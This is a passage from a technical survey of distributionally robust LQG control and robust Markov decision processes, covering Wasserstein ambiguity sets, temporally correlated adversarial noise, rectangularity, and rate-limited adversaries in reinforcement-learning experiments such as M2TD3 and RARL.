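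From some starting states, the outcome can still differ greatly between noise and an adversary. With a disturbance amplitude of 2, the scalar plant's invariant set runs from −5 to 5. If the state starts at 7, an adversary can force it outside its limits in six steps. If coin flips choose the disturbance instead, and the controller is the same simple one, the state has only about a 1.6 percent chance of leaving its limits. Otherwise it enters the invariant set and stays there.

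Wu and colleagues use this division to certify safety when the noise distribution is unknown. They first compute an invariant set from the plant's equations and the range of the noise, without using probabilities. They then use a finite number of noise samples to find starting states from which the plant is likely to reach that set without breaking a limit on the way. The samples must be independent. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because an unlucky set of samples could make the noise look milder than it is.

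## Uncertain noise distributions, with and without independence over time

A designer who knows the range of the noise may still have to estimate its distribution from records. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, warn that a controller tuned to such an estimate often disappoints, because the optimisation can amplify the estimate's errors. Distributionally robust control allows for these errors. The designer takes the estimate as a nominal distribution and considers every distribution close enough to it. Together these form the ambiguity set. The adversary, "Nature", picks the distribution in the set with the highest expected cost, and the designer looks for the control law that makes this cost as low as possible:

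minimise over control laws [ max over P in the ambiguity set of E_P(cost) ].

The cost is the usual LQG cost, a weighted sum of squared states and squared control actions. The adversary chooses only the noise distribution, and the noise is still drawn at random from it. How much the adversary can coordinate disturbances over time depends mainly on whether the designer defines a separate set of allowed distributions for each step or a single set for the noise sequence over the whole run.

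### The Wasserstein distance

Most of this work measures closeness with the 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another:

W(P, Q)² = min E‖ξ − ξ′‖²,

where ξ follows P, ξ′ follows Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing their values. For example, take a coin flip that gives +1 or −1 and turn it into one that gives +1.5 or −1.5. The cheapest pairing moves each value outwards by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. A coin that gives +1.5 or −0.5 is also 0.5 away, because both values shift by 0.5 in the same direction.

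For two Gaussian distributions of a single number, the squared distance is

W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Within a distance r of noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the standard deviation can therefore rise to at most 1 + r.

A Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a given radius of a nominal distribution, limits the average squared displacement but not the amplitude or the rate of change. For instance, a radius of 1 permits a displacement of 10 with a probability of 1 percent.

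### A separate set for each step

*Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2023) gives the initial state, each disturbance and each sensor error its own Wasserstein ball around a Gaussian distribution. Every noise term must have zero mean and be independent of the others, so the adversary can make the noise larger or change the shape of its distribution but can't correlate it over time. The paper proves that a controller linear in the measurements is optimal, even though the balls contain many non-Gaussian distributions for which the best controller could be nonlinear. It also proves that the worst distribution is Gaussian, so the robust controller is an ordinary LQG controller designed for somewhat different noise.

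In an LQG controller, the noise distribution affects only the Kalman filter, not the feedback gain. Taşkesen and colleagues point out that exact measurements need no filter, so the usual controller is then already robust to uncertainty in the noise distribution. For the slow plant, the robust law is still u = −0.1x, which leaves the plant just as vulnerable to a constant push.

Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, extend the result to other distance measures and to runs of unlimited length. Instead of independence, they require only that the average product of any two different noise terms is zero. For zero-mean noise, this rules out correlation but not every kind of dependence. For example, a large push may make another large push of random sign more likely. A constant push violates the condition because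 the product of two equal pushes is positive.

Under this condition, Nature does best with a mean of zero, because the controller could cancel a known bias. The worst-case covariance is at least as large as the nominal one in every direction. As a simple safeguard, Taşkesen and colleagues suggest scaling up the nominal covariance and designing an ordinary LQG controller for the scaled version. The scaling has to be uneven, because multiplying all the covariances by the same factor leaves the Kalman filter unchanged.

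Independence alone doesn't prevent coordination if the noise may have a non-zero mean. The fixed sequence −1, +1 is independent in the formal sense, because the first value reveals nothing new about the second. An example in Lanzetti, Terpin and Dörfler (2024), in *Optimality of Linear Policies for Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator*, shows the effect. The plant is

x(t+1) = −x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

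starting at zero, with a cost of x(2)² + (u(0)² + u(1)²)/2. The nominal distribution is no noise at all and the radius is 1, so the mean square of each disturbance can't exceed 1. If Nature may use a different distribution at each step, the best law is u(1) = x(1), with a worst-case cost of 3/2. If the distribution must be the same at both steps, the best law is u(1) = (2/3)x(1), with a worst-case cost of 4/3. The second law's cost rises to 2, however, if the disturbance is −1 and then +1. The zero-mean condition in the 2023 paper excludes that sequence.

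Lanzetti and colleagues' general result covers only noise that is independent over time and has the same distribution at every step. With a Gaussian nominal distribution, linear policies are again optimal. The adversary may still choose a non-zero mean, but it must stay constant throughout the run, like a steady push.

### One set for the whole run

Nylöf and colleagues put the initial state and all disturbances and sensor errors into one vector and place a single Wasserstein ball around its nominal distribution. An adversary choosing a distribution from this ball can correlate any noise terms and give them non-zero means.

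The integrator that opens the discussion of memory shows how much this can matter. Suppose the nominal pushes are independent, with variance 1, over 100 steps. With a separate ball of radius 0.1 at each step, zero-mean independent noise can raise the standard deviation of the final state from 10 to 11. Squared distances add up over independent steps, so the smallest single ball that contains all these distributions has a radius of 0.1 × √100 = 1. Within that ball, Nature can add the average of the 100 original pushes to each one, which doubles the final state and raises its standard deviation to 20.

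For T steps and a radius of r√T, the worst standard deviation is √T + rT, so on a long enough run the rT that Nature adds exceeds the √T from the original noise. In the 100-step example, the correlation between any two pushes is only 0.03, so an autocorrelation test on a record of that length would be very unlikely to detect it.

### Why the separation principle fails

The two parts of an LQG controller can be designed separately because of the separation principle. With independent noise, the state estimate contains all the information in past measurements that helps predict the future, but correlated noise breaks this principle. Suppose the controller has just brought a plant back to zero after a long series of pushes in one direction. If the noise tends to persist, the next push will probably be in the same direction. The best control action therefore depends on the direction of the earlier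 pushes, even though the state is zero in either case.

When the designer knows the correlation, adding a noise model to the state restores the principle. Here Nature chooses the correlation, so Nylöf and colleagues needed a proof that doesn't rely on the principle. They first have the controller remove the effect of its actions from the measurements by simulating a noise-free copy of the plant under the same actions and subtracting the copy's output from the real output. The remainder, called the purified output, depends on the noise but not on the control law, which makes the problem convex.

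The proof then traps the value of the game between two bounds. For the upper bound, the controller may use only affine policies, which apply a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the purified outputs so far. Nature gets a larger set than before, limited only by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the noise. With an affine policy and squared costs, nothing else about the distribution affects the expected cost. The limit uses the Gelbrich distance from the nominal values μ̂ and Σ̂,

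G² = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr[Σ + Σ̂ − 2(Σ̂^½ Σ Σ̂^½)^½],

which never exceeds the Wasserstein distance and reduces to the Gaussian formula above for a single number.

For the lower bound, Nature moves first and may only shift and stretch the nominal distribution. The proof assumes this distribution is elliptical, which for a smooth density means its contours are ellipsoids. The distribution remains elliptical after shifting and stretching. In an elliptical distribution, the best prediction of one part from another is affine, so the controller's best reply is an affine policy.

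The expected cost is convex in the policy and linear in the noise's mean and second moments, so the two bounds are equal by a minimax theorem. Allowing nonlinear policies or more complicated noise distributions therefore doesn't change the lowest worst-case cost the controller can achieve.

The theorem applies to a known linear plant with quadratic costs, a finite horizon and no hard limits on the state or the control action. The noise must affect the cost, and its nominal distribution must be elliptical with an invertible covariance. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over ellipsoids are elliptical, but a sequence of independent coin flips is not. Gaussian noise is the only elliptical noise that is independent from step to step, so any other nominal distribution the theorem allows has some dependence over time.

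### The worst distribution and how to find it

The worst distribution is a shifted and stretched version of the nominal one. If the nominal mean is zero and the policy has no offset, Nature only stretches. In a direction where one unit of squared noise costs λ, it multiplies the noise by

c / (c − λ),

where c is a price on squared displacement, larger than every λ and set so that the stretching exactly uses up the radius. This price has the same role as γ² in the H-infinity game. Nature stretches the most expensive directions most, and since these usually span several time steps, the stretching creates correlation. In the 100-step integrator, 100 equal pushes form the only direction that costs anything. There λ = 100 and c = 200, which gives the factor of 2 found above.

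Nylöf and colleagues compute the controller and the worst distribution together:

1. Start from the nominal mean and covariance.
2. Find the best affine policy for the current moments by solving a set of linear equations.
3. Find Nature's best reply to that policy, using a one-dimensional search for c.
4. Move the current moments part of the way towards that reply, then return to step 2.

The procedure stops when the upper and lower bounds are close enough. It is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for optimising over a convex set. In the paper's timing runs, with a horizon of five time steps, choosing step sizes adaptively made the method about twenty times faster than a fixed schedule. The commercial solver MOSEK, applied to an equivalent problem, ran out of memory when the plant had more than 15 state variables.

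### A test on a power network

The paper tests the controller on a simulated ring of 20 buses, the nodes of a power network. The state is the voltage angle and frequency deviation at each bus. The controller can act on the frequency at every bus but gets noisy measurements of it at only every second bus. The run lasts two steps. The paper compares the new controller with LQG and with the controller of Taşkesen and colleagues, which assumes that the noise is independent over time. The true noise covariance is the nominal one plus κ times a randomly drawn correlation matrix, and the reported costs are averages over ten draws.

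The new controller has the lowest cost once κ exceeds 0.15, and below that it is only mildly conservative. LQG must have the lowest cost at κ = 0, because it is designed for exactly that noise. A larger κ also makes the noise stronger, and at κ = 10 each variance is eleven times its nominal value. A uniform increase in noise power multiplies all three costs by the same factor, so it doesn't favour any controller. But the added matrix also correlates different buses at the same moment and correlates disturbances with sensor errors, so correlation over time may account for only part of the new controller's advantage.

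Correlation makes noise only slightly more harmful over two steps. In the integrator with r = 0.1, the worst correlated noise produces a standard deviation 4 percent above that of the worst independent noise after two steps and 82 percent above it after 100. The two-step experiment therefore can't show how the controllers would compare over a long run.

The choice of radii also limits the comparison. The new controller uses a single radius of 1.77, while the independence-based one uses 1 for the initial state and each disturbance, and 0.25 for each sensor error. The squares of these separate radii sum to about 1.77², so the single ball is just large enough to contain the separate ones. But the single ball also allows the whole 1.77 to fall on one noise term, so the two sets differ in more than correlation. The paper reports only this combination of radii, and others would probably change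 the threshold of 0.15.

### Runs of unlimited length

An affine policy with separate weights for every step becomes unwieldy on a long run. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon* (Kargin, Hajar and colleagues, 2023) studies infinitely long runs and allows arbitrary correlation. *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control* (Kargin, Hajar and colleagues, 2024) gives a provably convergent algorithm for the same problem. The radius of the ball grows as r√T, as in the integrator example. The 2024 paper minimises regret against a controller that knows all future disturbances, and considers only linear policies that stay the same over time.

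*The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (Hajar, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) solves the corresponding problem for expected cost, again allowing noise to be correlated over time. If the nominal noise is independent, the controller approaches the H2 design as r shrinks to zero and the H-infinity design as r grows. The designer can therefore use r to choose any degree of caution between the two.

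For a fixed controller, their formula multiplies the noise at each frequency by c/(c − G²), where G is the gain from the noise to the cost at that frequency. For the slow plant, with squared error as the cost and nominal noise of variance 1, the largest possible standard deviations of the state are:

| r | Zero-mean independent noise | Noise with any correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
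| 0.1 | 2.52 | 3.05 |
| 0.3 | 2.98 | 4.74 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 11.3 |

At r = 0.1, the worst correlated noise has 7 percent more power than the nominal noise, while the worst independent noise has 21 percent more. The correlated noise still does more harm because its extra power is at low frequencies. The figures for the oscillating plant are nearly the same, since a Wasserstein ball allows the disturbance to reverse every two steps. If the source is known to have a rate limit, the designer would have to add that limit as a separate constraint.

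Kargin and colleagues find a similar pattern in an aircraft model with four state variables. The worst disturbance is almost white at r = 0.01, and its spectrum develops sharp peaks as r grows. Their optimal controller has no exact form with a finite number of internal variables, so they approximate the worst disturbance's spectrum by a ratio of polynomials. At r = 1, degree-two polynomials raise the worst-case regret only from 302 to 303, while degree-one polynomials raise it to more than 33,000.

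In 210-step simulations, averaged over 1,000 trials, the infinite-horizon controller had a lower cost than two finite-horizon robust controllers in all four noise conditions, including independent noise. The finite-horizon controllers planned for 30 steps and then started again, so the result partly reflects their short planning horizon.

### The amount of data needed

Allowing any correlation also makes the distribution harder to estimate. Martin and Belgioioso centre a single ball on recorded noise trajectories, allow correlation over time, and require a mean of zero. Their robust linear controller has a higher cost than the best linear controller for the true distribution, and the gap grows at most linearly with the ball's radius when the radius is small, and at most quadratically when it is larger.

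Under their bound, the number of recorded trajectories needed to keep the extra cost within a fraction ε with high probability grows as 1/ε^d, where d is the length of the whole noise vector. The power network above has d = 140 even with a horizon of two, so halving ε multiplies that number by 2^140, or about 10^42. The bound covers the worst case, and a real design may need far fewer recordings. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across steps, each step of a recording provides another sample of the same distribution, and the number of dimensions to estimate no longer grows with the length of the run.

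## Decision processes whose dynamics an adversary can change only slowly

The adversaries so far have mostly added disturbances to a plant whose equations the designer knows. An adversary can also change the equations, for example by making a robot's leg heavier or the floor more slippery. Reinforcement learning researchers usually study this case with Markov decision processes, which don't require the plant to be linear. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) brings together the main results.

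### Known and uncertain transition probabilities

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent, the usual name for the controller in this field, takes action a in state s. The full table of these probabilities is the transition kernel. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

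r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …,

where r(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

The value v(s) is the largest expected total the agent can get from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Value iteration starts from any guess for v and applies the right-hand side again and again. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1 percent of its original size after 44 passes.

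In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the transition kernel belongs to an uncertainty set. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward under the worst kernel in the set. In the basic version, the adversary picks one kernel before the run and keeps it.

### Rectangularity

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state–action pair without restricting its choice for any other pair. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary's choices for different states are independent, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. The name comes from the rectangle, where the value of one coordinate doesn't limit the other.

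With an sa-rectangular set, the Bellman equation needs only one change:

v(s) = max over a of [ min over P(· | s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] ].

The adversary solves a small problem for each state-action pair, and the solutions always combine into one permitted transition kernel. Value iteration converges as fast as before. Grand-Clément explains this by treating the adversary as an agent in its own MDP, whose actions are transition probabilities. Rectangularity lets the adversary make each choice independently of the others, just as an ordinary agent can choose its action in one state regardless of its actions elsewhere.

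*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the drawback with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Under rectangularity, the adversary can choose the mass and length at each step independently of their previous values. The pendulum could be heavy whenever the motor lifts it and light whenever it falls, so every swing takes more energy than it gives back. A policy that guards against this will be very cautious, although no real pendulum behaves this way.

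### Coupling across states and across time

A real pendulum has the same mass at the top and bottom of its swing, which links its dynamics across states. The mass also can't change abruptly, which links the dynamics across time. Grand-Clément shows that the link between states can lose its effect without the link over time. Suppose the adversary may choose a new kernel from the set at every step, after seeing the current state. Only the transitions out of that state matter at that step, and the adversary can switch kernels before the next one. The worst case is then the same as for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original set, so a shared mass protects the agent only if the mass can't change abruptly.

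An example adapted from Grand-Clément has two states and no choice of actions. The reward is 1 when the process stays in the same state and 0 when it moves. A single parameter λ is the probability that the next state is the first one, whatever the current state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a start in the first state, the worst fixed λ is about 0.47, which gives an expected discounted reward of 4.99. An adversary that can change λ freely sets it to 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the process moves at every step and earns nothing.

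A rate limit gives a result in between. If λ can change by at most 0.2 per step, the adversary can use λ = 0.4 in the first state and λ = 0.6 in the second. The process then stays in its current state with probability 0.4 at every step, so the worst case is no higher than 4. A limit of 0.001 hardly changes the 4.99.

Coupling over time can also help the agent learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a reward. The adversary decides which one, and can't mix the two. If the adversary has to decide once for the whole run, the agent can try an action at random and knows the right one from then on. With γ = 0.9, this earns 4.29. If the adversary can decide again on every visit, the agent has nothing to learn, and the most it can guarantee is 2.37, by choosing at random each time.

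### Why coupled sets are hard

For a general convex uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof in Grand-Clément's introduction, adapted from earlier work, uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route along the edges of a network can visit every node exactly once and return to its start.

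The proof turns the network into an MDP with one state per node and a single action. The agent earns 1 whenever it is at the starting node, so the adversary wants it to return as rarely as possible. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the edges, but the probabilities leading into each node must also add up to 1. This extra rule couples the states. It means that the average time between visits to the starting node can't exceed n, the number of nodes, and that the total reward is at least

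1/(1 − γⁿ).

The adversary can reach this minimum only if the agent returns after exactly n steps every time, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. A method that always computes the worst case would therefore also determine whether a network has such a cycle. Without the coupling, the problem would be easy, because the adversary could choose each node's probabilities separately.

With coupled sets, the agent may also need to remember its whole history to act optimally, and the best policy may depend on where the run starts.

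### Coupled sets with more structure

In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study sets that limit the total error in the kernel, measured by a single norm. Such a set is a ball, while a rectangular set that contains it is more like a cube. The ball fills 52 percent of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25 percent in ten. Most of the cube then lies near its corners, where many probabilities are badly wrong at once, so a policy designed for the whole cube mostly protects against unlikely cases.

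Kumar and colleagues note that the usual hardness proof relies on sets with many linear constraints, so it doesn't apply to these balls. That alone doesn't provide a fast algorithm. Their method divides the error budget among the state–action pairs. Each fixed division gives an sa-rectangular set, for which the worst case is much easier to find, and the adversary then picks the most harmful division. The worst kernel differs from the nominal one by a rank-one matrix, which greatly narrows the search. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, credit this group with a polynomial-time method for the L1 norm, which sums absolute errors.

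Wang and Si instead have the agent learn the kernel during the run. They measure performance by the long-run average reward and assume that the adversary keeps one kernel throughout. If a learning policy's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps under every kernel in the set, its average reward approaches the best possible for whichever kernel the adversary chose. No policy can guarantee more than the lowest of these best averages, so the learning policy is optimal in the worst case, even without rectangularity.

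The result requires that the agent can recover from early mistakes. Wang and Si give an example without this property in which every policy has regret proportional to the length of the run. Learning can also perform poorly at the start, so they propose a policy that acts as if the worst kernel were the true one, tests whether the observations fit it, and switches to learning for a while if they don't. All of this assumes that the kernel never changes, so the theorem doesn't cover even slow drift.

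Some forms of coupling do not change the worst case. In an r-rectangular set, the transition probabilities are known mixtures of r unknown distributions, which many states can share. Grand-Clément shows that if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, the worst case is the same as for the surrounding sa-rectangular set. The problem is then easy to solve, but the agent gains no protection from the coupling. If the reward does depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even when r = 1.

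Other researchers improve the policy in small steps and search for a bad kernel after each one. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) extends such methods to continuous time. Veeravalli et al. note that a version based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm has convergence guarantees for coupled sets too, though its convergence rate has an extra factor.

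### A budget of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit the number of states whose transition probabilities may differ from the nominal model. In those states, the probabilities may take any value in their uncertainty set. They support this limit with probabilistic guarantees. For example, if each of 100 states deviates independently with probability 5 percent, the chance that more than ten deviate is about 1 percent. That estimate would fail if a common cause, such as cold weather, affected many states at once.

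In the adaptive version, the adversary can deviate from the nominal model at most k times during a run. Grand-Clément solves it with an augmented state (s, j), where j is the number of deviations so far. At each step, the adversary either keeps the nominal probabilities and leaves j unchanged, or picks the worst permitted ones and raises j by 1. Once j reaches k, the adversary must keep the nominal probabilities. The problem is rectangular again in this larger state space, which has only k + 1 copies of the original states.

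The method assumes that the agent knows j. Grand-Clément questions this because an agent normally sees the next state but not the probabilities that produced it. An unlikely transition may therefore be a deviation or just chance.

An adversary with a budget of five deviations, each a push of at most 1, can still move the slow plant to 4.10 and the oscillating plant to 4.12, because it can time the pushes freely and reverse them at will. This budget reduces the worst case for both plants by about 60 percent, whereas a rate limit of 0.2 leaves the slow plant's worst case at 10 and lowers the oscillating plant's to 2.47. The budget is therefore suited to rare faults and the rate limit to gradual changes.

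Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalised the budget in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*. In Grand-Clément's account of their model, the adversary reveals its choices as the run proceeds, and each new choice must be compatible with the earlier ones.

### A bound on parameter change

Zouitine and colleagues describe the kernel by a vector of physical parameters ψ, such as the pendulum's mass and length, and require

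‖ψ(t+1) − ψ(t)‖ ≤ L.

Here the rate limit used earlier for additive disturbances applies to the plant's parameters. Examples are a rod that wears down and traffic that changes while a driver crosses a town.

As with additive disturbances, the solution is to add the current parameter to the state. The adversary then chooses a change b of size at most L. If it sees the agent's action first, the Bellman equation becomes

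v(s, ψ) = max over a of [ min over b of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a; ψ + b) v(s′, ψ + b) ] ].

Value iteration converges for this equation as well. Suppose two guesses v₁ and v₂ differ by at most d at every pair (s, ψ). For any pair and action, the adversary's best choice under v₂ is also available under v₁, where it gives an expected total at most γd higher. The minimum under v₁ is therefore at most γd above the minimum under v₂, and swapping the two guesses gives the same bound in the other direction. Maximizing over actions doesn't widen the gap. Each pass thus multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so all guesses converge to the same solution.

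The proof doesn't need the original set to be rectangular, because the changes available at one pair (s, ψ) don't depend on what the adversary would do at another pair. The result is a separate worst case for each starting parameter, which matters when L is small because the adversary may need most of the run to reach the most harmful values.

### What the agent can observe

The convergence proof assumes that the agent sees ψ, which a real robot often can't measure. Zouitine and colleagues therefore test three versions of their method:

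| Version | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| Oracle-TC | Current state and true parameters |
| Stacked-TC | Current state, previous state and previous action |
| TC | Current state only |

Stacked-TC works on the same principle as a disturbance observer, since the last transition contains information about the parameters that produced it. One transition may not be enough to identify them all. While a hopping robot is in the air, for instance, its transitions contain no information about the floor's friction.

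Without access to ψ, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on what the agent observes, and value iteration may not converge. Zouitine and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for these versions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step changes the reward by at most Lr and the transition probabilities by at most Lp in total, the worst-case return changes per step by at most

γLp/(1 − γ)² + Lr/(1 − γ).

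With their discount factor of 0.99, the first term is 9,900 Lp, while the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once Lp is above about 0.01. It is also of little use for their experiments, which use the deterministic simulator MuJoCo. In MuJoCo, making a leg slightly heavier slightly changes the next state. Under the theorem's distance measure, any two different deterministic outcomes are as far apart as possible, however similar they are.

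### Tests on simulated robots

The experiments cover five MuJoCo tasks in which a simulated robot must run, hop, walk or stand up. In each task, three parameters vary, such as floor friction and the masses of body parts, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. Zouitine and colleagues set L = 0.001 so that a parameter can cross its whole range in an episode of 1,000 steps. If L limits the Euclidean norm of the change, moving all three parameters from one extreme to the other would take 1,732 steps. Either way, the change is much slower than in the running example, where a full reversal takes ten steps.

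The rate-limited methods, marked by the prefix "TC", extend two existing methods, M2TD3 and RARL, which train a policy against an adversary without a rate limit. The comparison also includes TD3, a standard algorithm trained only at the reference parameters, and domain randomisation, which trains with randomly drawn parameters and aims for good average performance. Each method trained for five million steps with each of ten random seeds.

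To test the policies, they trained a new slow adversary against each one. They also ran static tests, in which the parameters stay fixed during an episode, at 1,000 grid points covering the whole range. They report each score v as

(v − v(TD3)) / |v(M2TD3) − v(TD3)|,

so TD3 scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 if it does better than TD3. The averages over the five tasks are:

| Method | Slow adversary | Static, worst point | Static, average |
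|---|---|---|---|
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 ± 0.40 | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.91 ± 0.73 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.58 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| TC-RARL | 1.46 ± 0.60 | 0.92 ± 1.29 | 1.53 ± 0.64 |
| RARL | −0.08 ± 0.37 | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |

A score of 2.9 doesn't mean that TC-M2TD3 earned 2.9 times as much reward as M2TD3. It means that its improvement over TD3 was 2.9 times as large. The unscaled rewards show smaller gains against the slow adversary, and a large loss at the worst point on Ant:

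| Task | M2TD3, slow adversary | TC-M2TD3, slow adversary | M2TD3, worst point | TC-M2TD3, worst point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,622 | 7,181 | 2,323 | −271 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,671 | 6,516 | 2,032 | 3,287 |
| Hopper | 1,120 | 2,511 | 274 | 333 |
| HumanoidStandup | 102,839 | 129,183 | 71,901 | 73,428 |
| Walker | 4,078 | 4,964 | 2,214 | 2,604 |

Against the slow adversary, TC-M2TD3 scored between 22 and 124 percent higher than M2TD3. The scaling exaggerates differences on tasks where M2TD3 barely improves on TD3. HumanoidStandup is the clearest case, because M2TD3's unscaled reward is slightly below TD3's 104,877. The formula should therefore give M2TD3 a score of −1, but the paper lists it as 1. Excluding this task doesn't change the ranking, with averages of 2.62 for TC-M2TD3, 1.62 for domain randomisation and 1 for M2TD3.

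HumanoidStandup also obscures the benefit of observing the parameters. Over all five tasks, Stacked-TC-M2TD3 scores 2.10 against the slow adversary, less than the plain version, which sees only the current state. Without HumanoidStandup, the oracle version scores 3.41, the stacked version 2.98 and the plain version 2.62, which is the expected order.

Some of the gain may have little to do with robustness. Domain randomisation directly optimises the static average, so with perfect training no policy of the same kind could beat it on that measure, yet TC-M2TD3 beats it by a wide margin. One possible reason is that TC-M2TD3's critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, receives the current parameters. The critic that trains the agent in TC-RARL doesn't receive them, and TC-RARL does no better than domain randomisation.

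The slow adversary also falls far short of the worst case. A parameter that never changes satisfies any rate limit, so an adversary free to choose its starting point could hold Ant at its worst grid point and reduce TC-M2TD3's reward to −271. The trained adversary reduced it only to 7,181, close to the static average of 7,367. Zouitine and colleagues show that the adversaries' training had levelled off, so the shortfall is probably because the adversaries didn't choose where the parameters started, which largely determines what the policy faces when L = 0.001.

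### Does slow training sacrifice robustness?

Zouitine and colleagues argue that training against a slow adversary doesn't rule out policies that are optimal against an unrestricted one. If the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state, some worst-case adversary uses the same kernel throughout. The slow adversary can use this kernel too, because a kernel that never changes satisfies the rate limit.

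Grand-Clément proves the constant-kernel step, but it does not carry over when states share a parameter. In the two-state example, the free adversary follows a fixed rule that sets λ = 0 in the first state and λ = 1 in the second, but λ still jumps by 1 at every step, which the rate limit forbids. The argument works only if each state has its own parameters, an assumption that Zouitine and colleagues introduced their model to avoid. If the assumption held, a slow adversary that could start anywhere would be as harmful as a free one, and the rate limit would not make the policy any less cautious.

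In the static worst case, training against a slow adversary clearly reduced robustness on Ant and clearly increased it on HalfCheetah. On Ant, TC-M2TD3 scores −0.06 against M2TD3's 1.00, a difference of about twelve standard errors. On HalfCheetah, it does better than M2TD3 by about five standard errors. The differences on the other three tasks are less than one and a half standard errors, and the overall scores of 1.02 and 1.00 are far too close to separate, given their spreads.

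Ant has an unusually wide range of parameters, with front legs that can weigh up to 50 and 75 times their reference values. M2TD3 can include such extremes at any step of training. A slow adversary that starts from an ordinary value needs hundreds of steps to reach them, so the policy is trained on them less. This may explain the result, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

Zouitine and colleagues support their argument with a test in which the parameters change at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the limit used in training. Their policies mostly did well, but random changes aren't chosen to exploit a policy's weaknesses. M2TD3 did poorly, scoring 1,018 on Hopper, compared with 1,944 for TD3, which had no robust training. The test shows how much reward M2TD3's caution can lose under ordinary variation. Finding out whether training against a slow adversary sacrifices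 robustness to sudden changes would require training an adversary with no rate limit against each finished policy, and the paper reports no such test.

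## Temporally coupled attacks on trained policies

Liang and colleagues trained two attackers against each of their finished policies, one with a rate limit and one without, and measured how much reward the policy still earned. These attackers mostly change the policy's observations or actions, not the plant's parameters.

An attacker can interfere at several points in the loop. In an observation attack, the policy receives s + p instead of the true state s, while the plant is unaffected. In an action attack, the plant receives a + p instead of the policy's action a. A force attack pushes the plant directly, and its effects reach the policy only through later readings.

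A disturbance of the same amplitude can do very different harm depending on whether it is added to the actions or the readings. In the system behind the slow plant, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), adding 1 to every action acts as a constant push of 1 and drives the state to 10. Adding 1 to every reading moves the state only to −1, because the control law u = −0.1x passes on a tenth of the error. A neural network policy is not guaranteed to reduce the error in this way, since a small change in its input can cause a large change in its output.

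### Training against a learned adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced RARL, one of the two methods that Zouitine and colleagues later extended, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. RARL starts from the idea in H-infinity control that a modelling error acts on the plant like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, it is like an extra force on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained a second network to push the robot at chosen points, such as the feet or the torso, instead of listing every parameter that might be wrong.

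The agent trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed agent, and so on. At each step both networks see the same state and act at the same time, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The adversary's forces have a size limit but no rate limit, so this is a free adversary. The size limit also matters for training because, as Pinto and colleagues warn, very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task.

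"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" tested its method, RARL, on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies per task from different random initializations. On four tasks, the RARL policies earned more reward on average than policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary, even when nothing disturbed the robot during the test. On the fifth, balancing a pendulum on a cart, the two methods did equally well because the task was easy.

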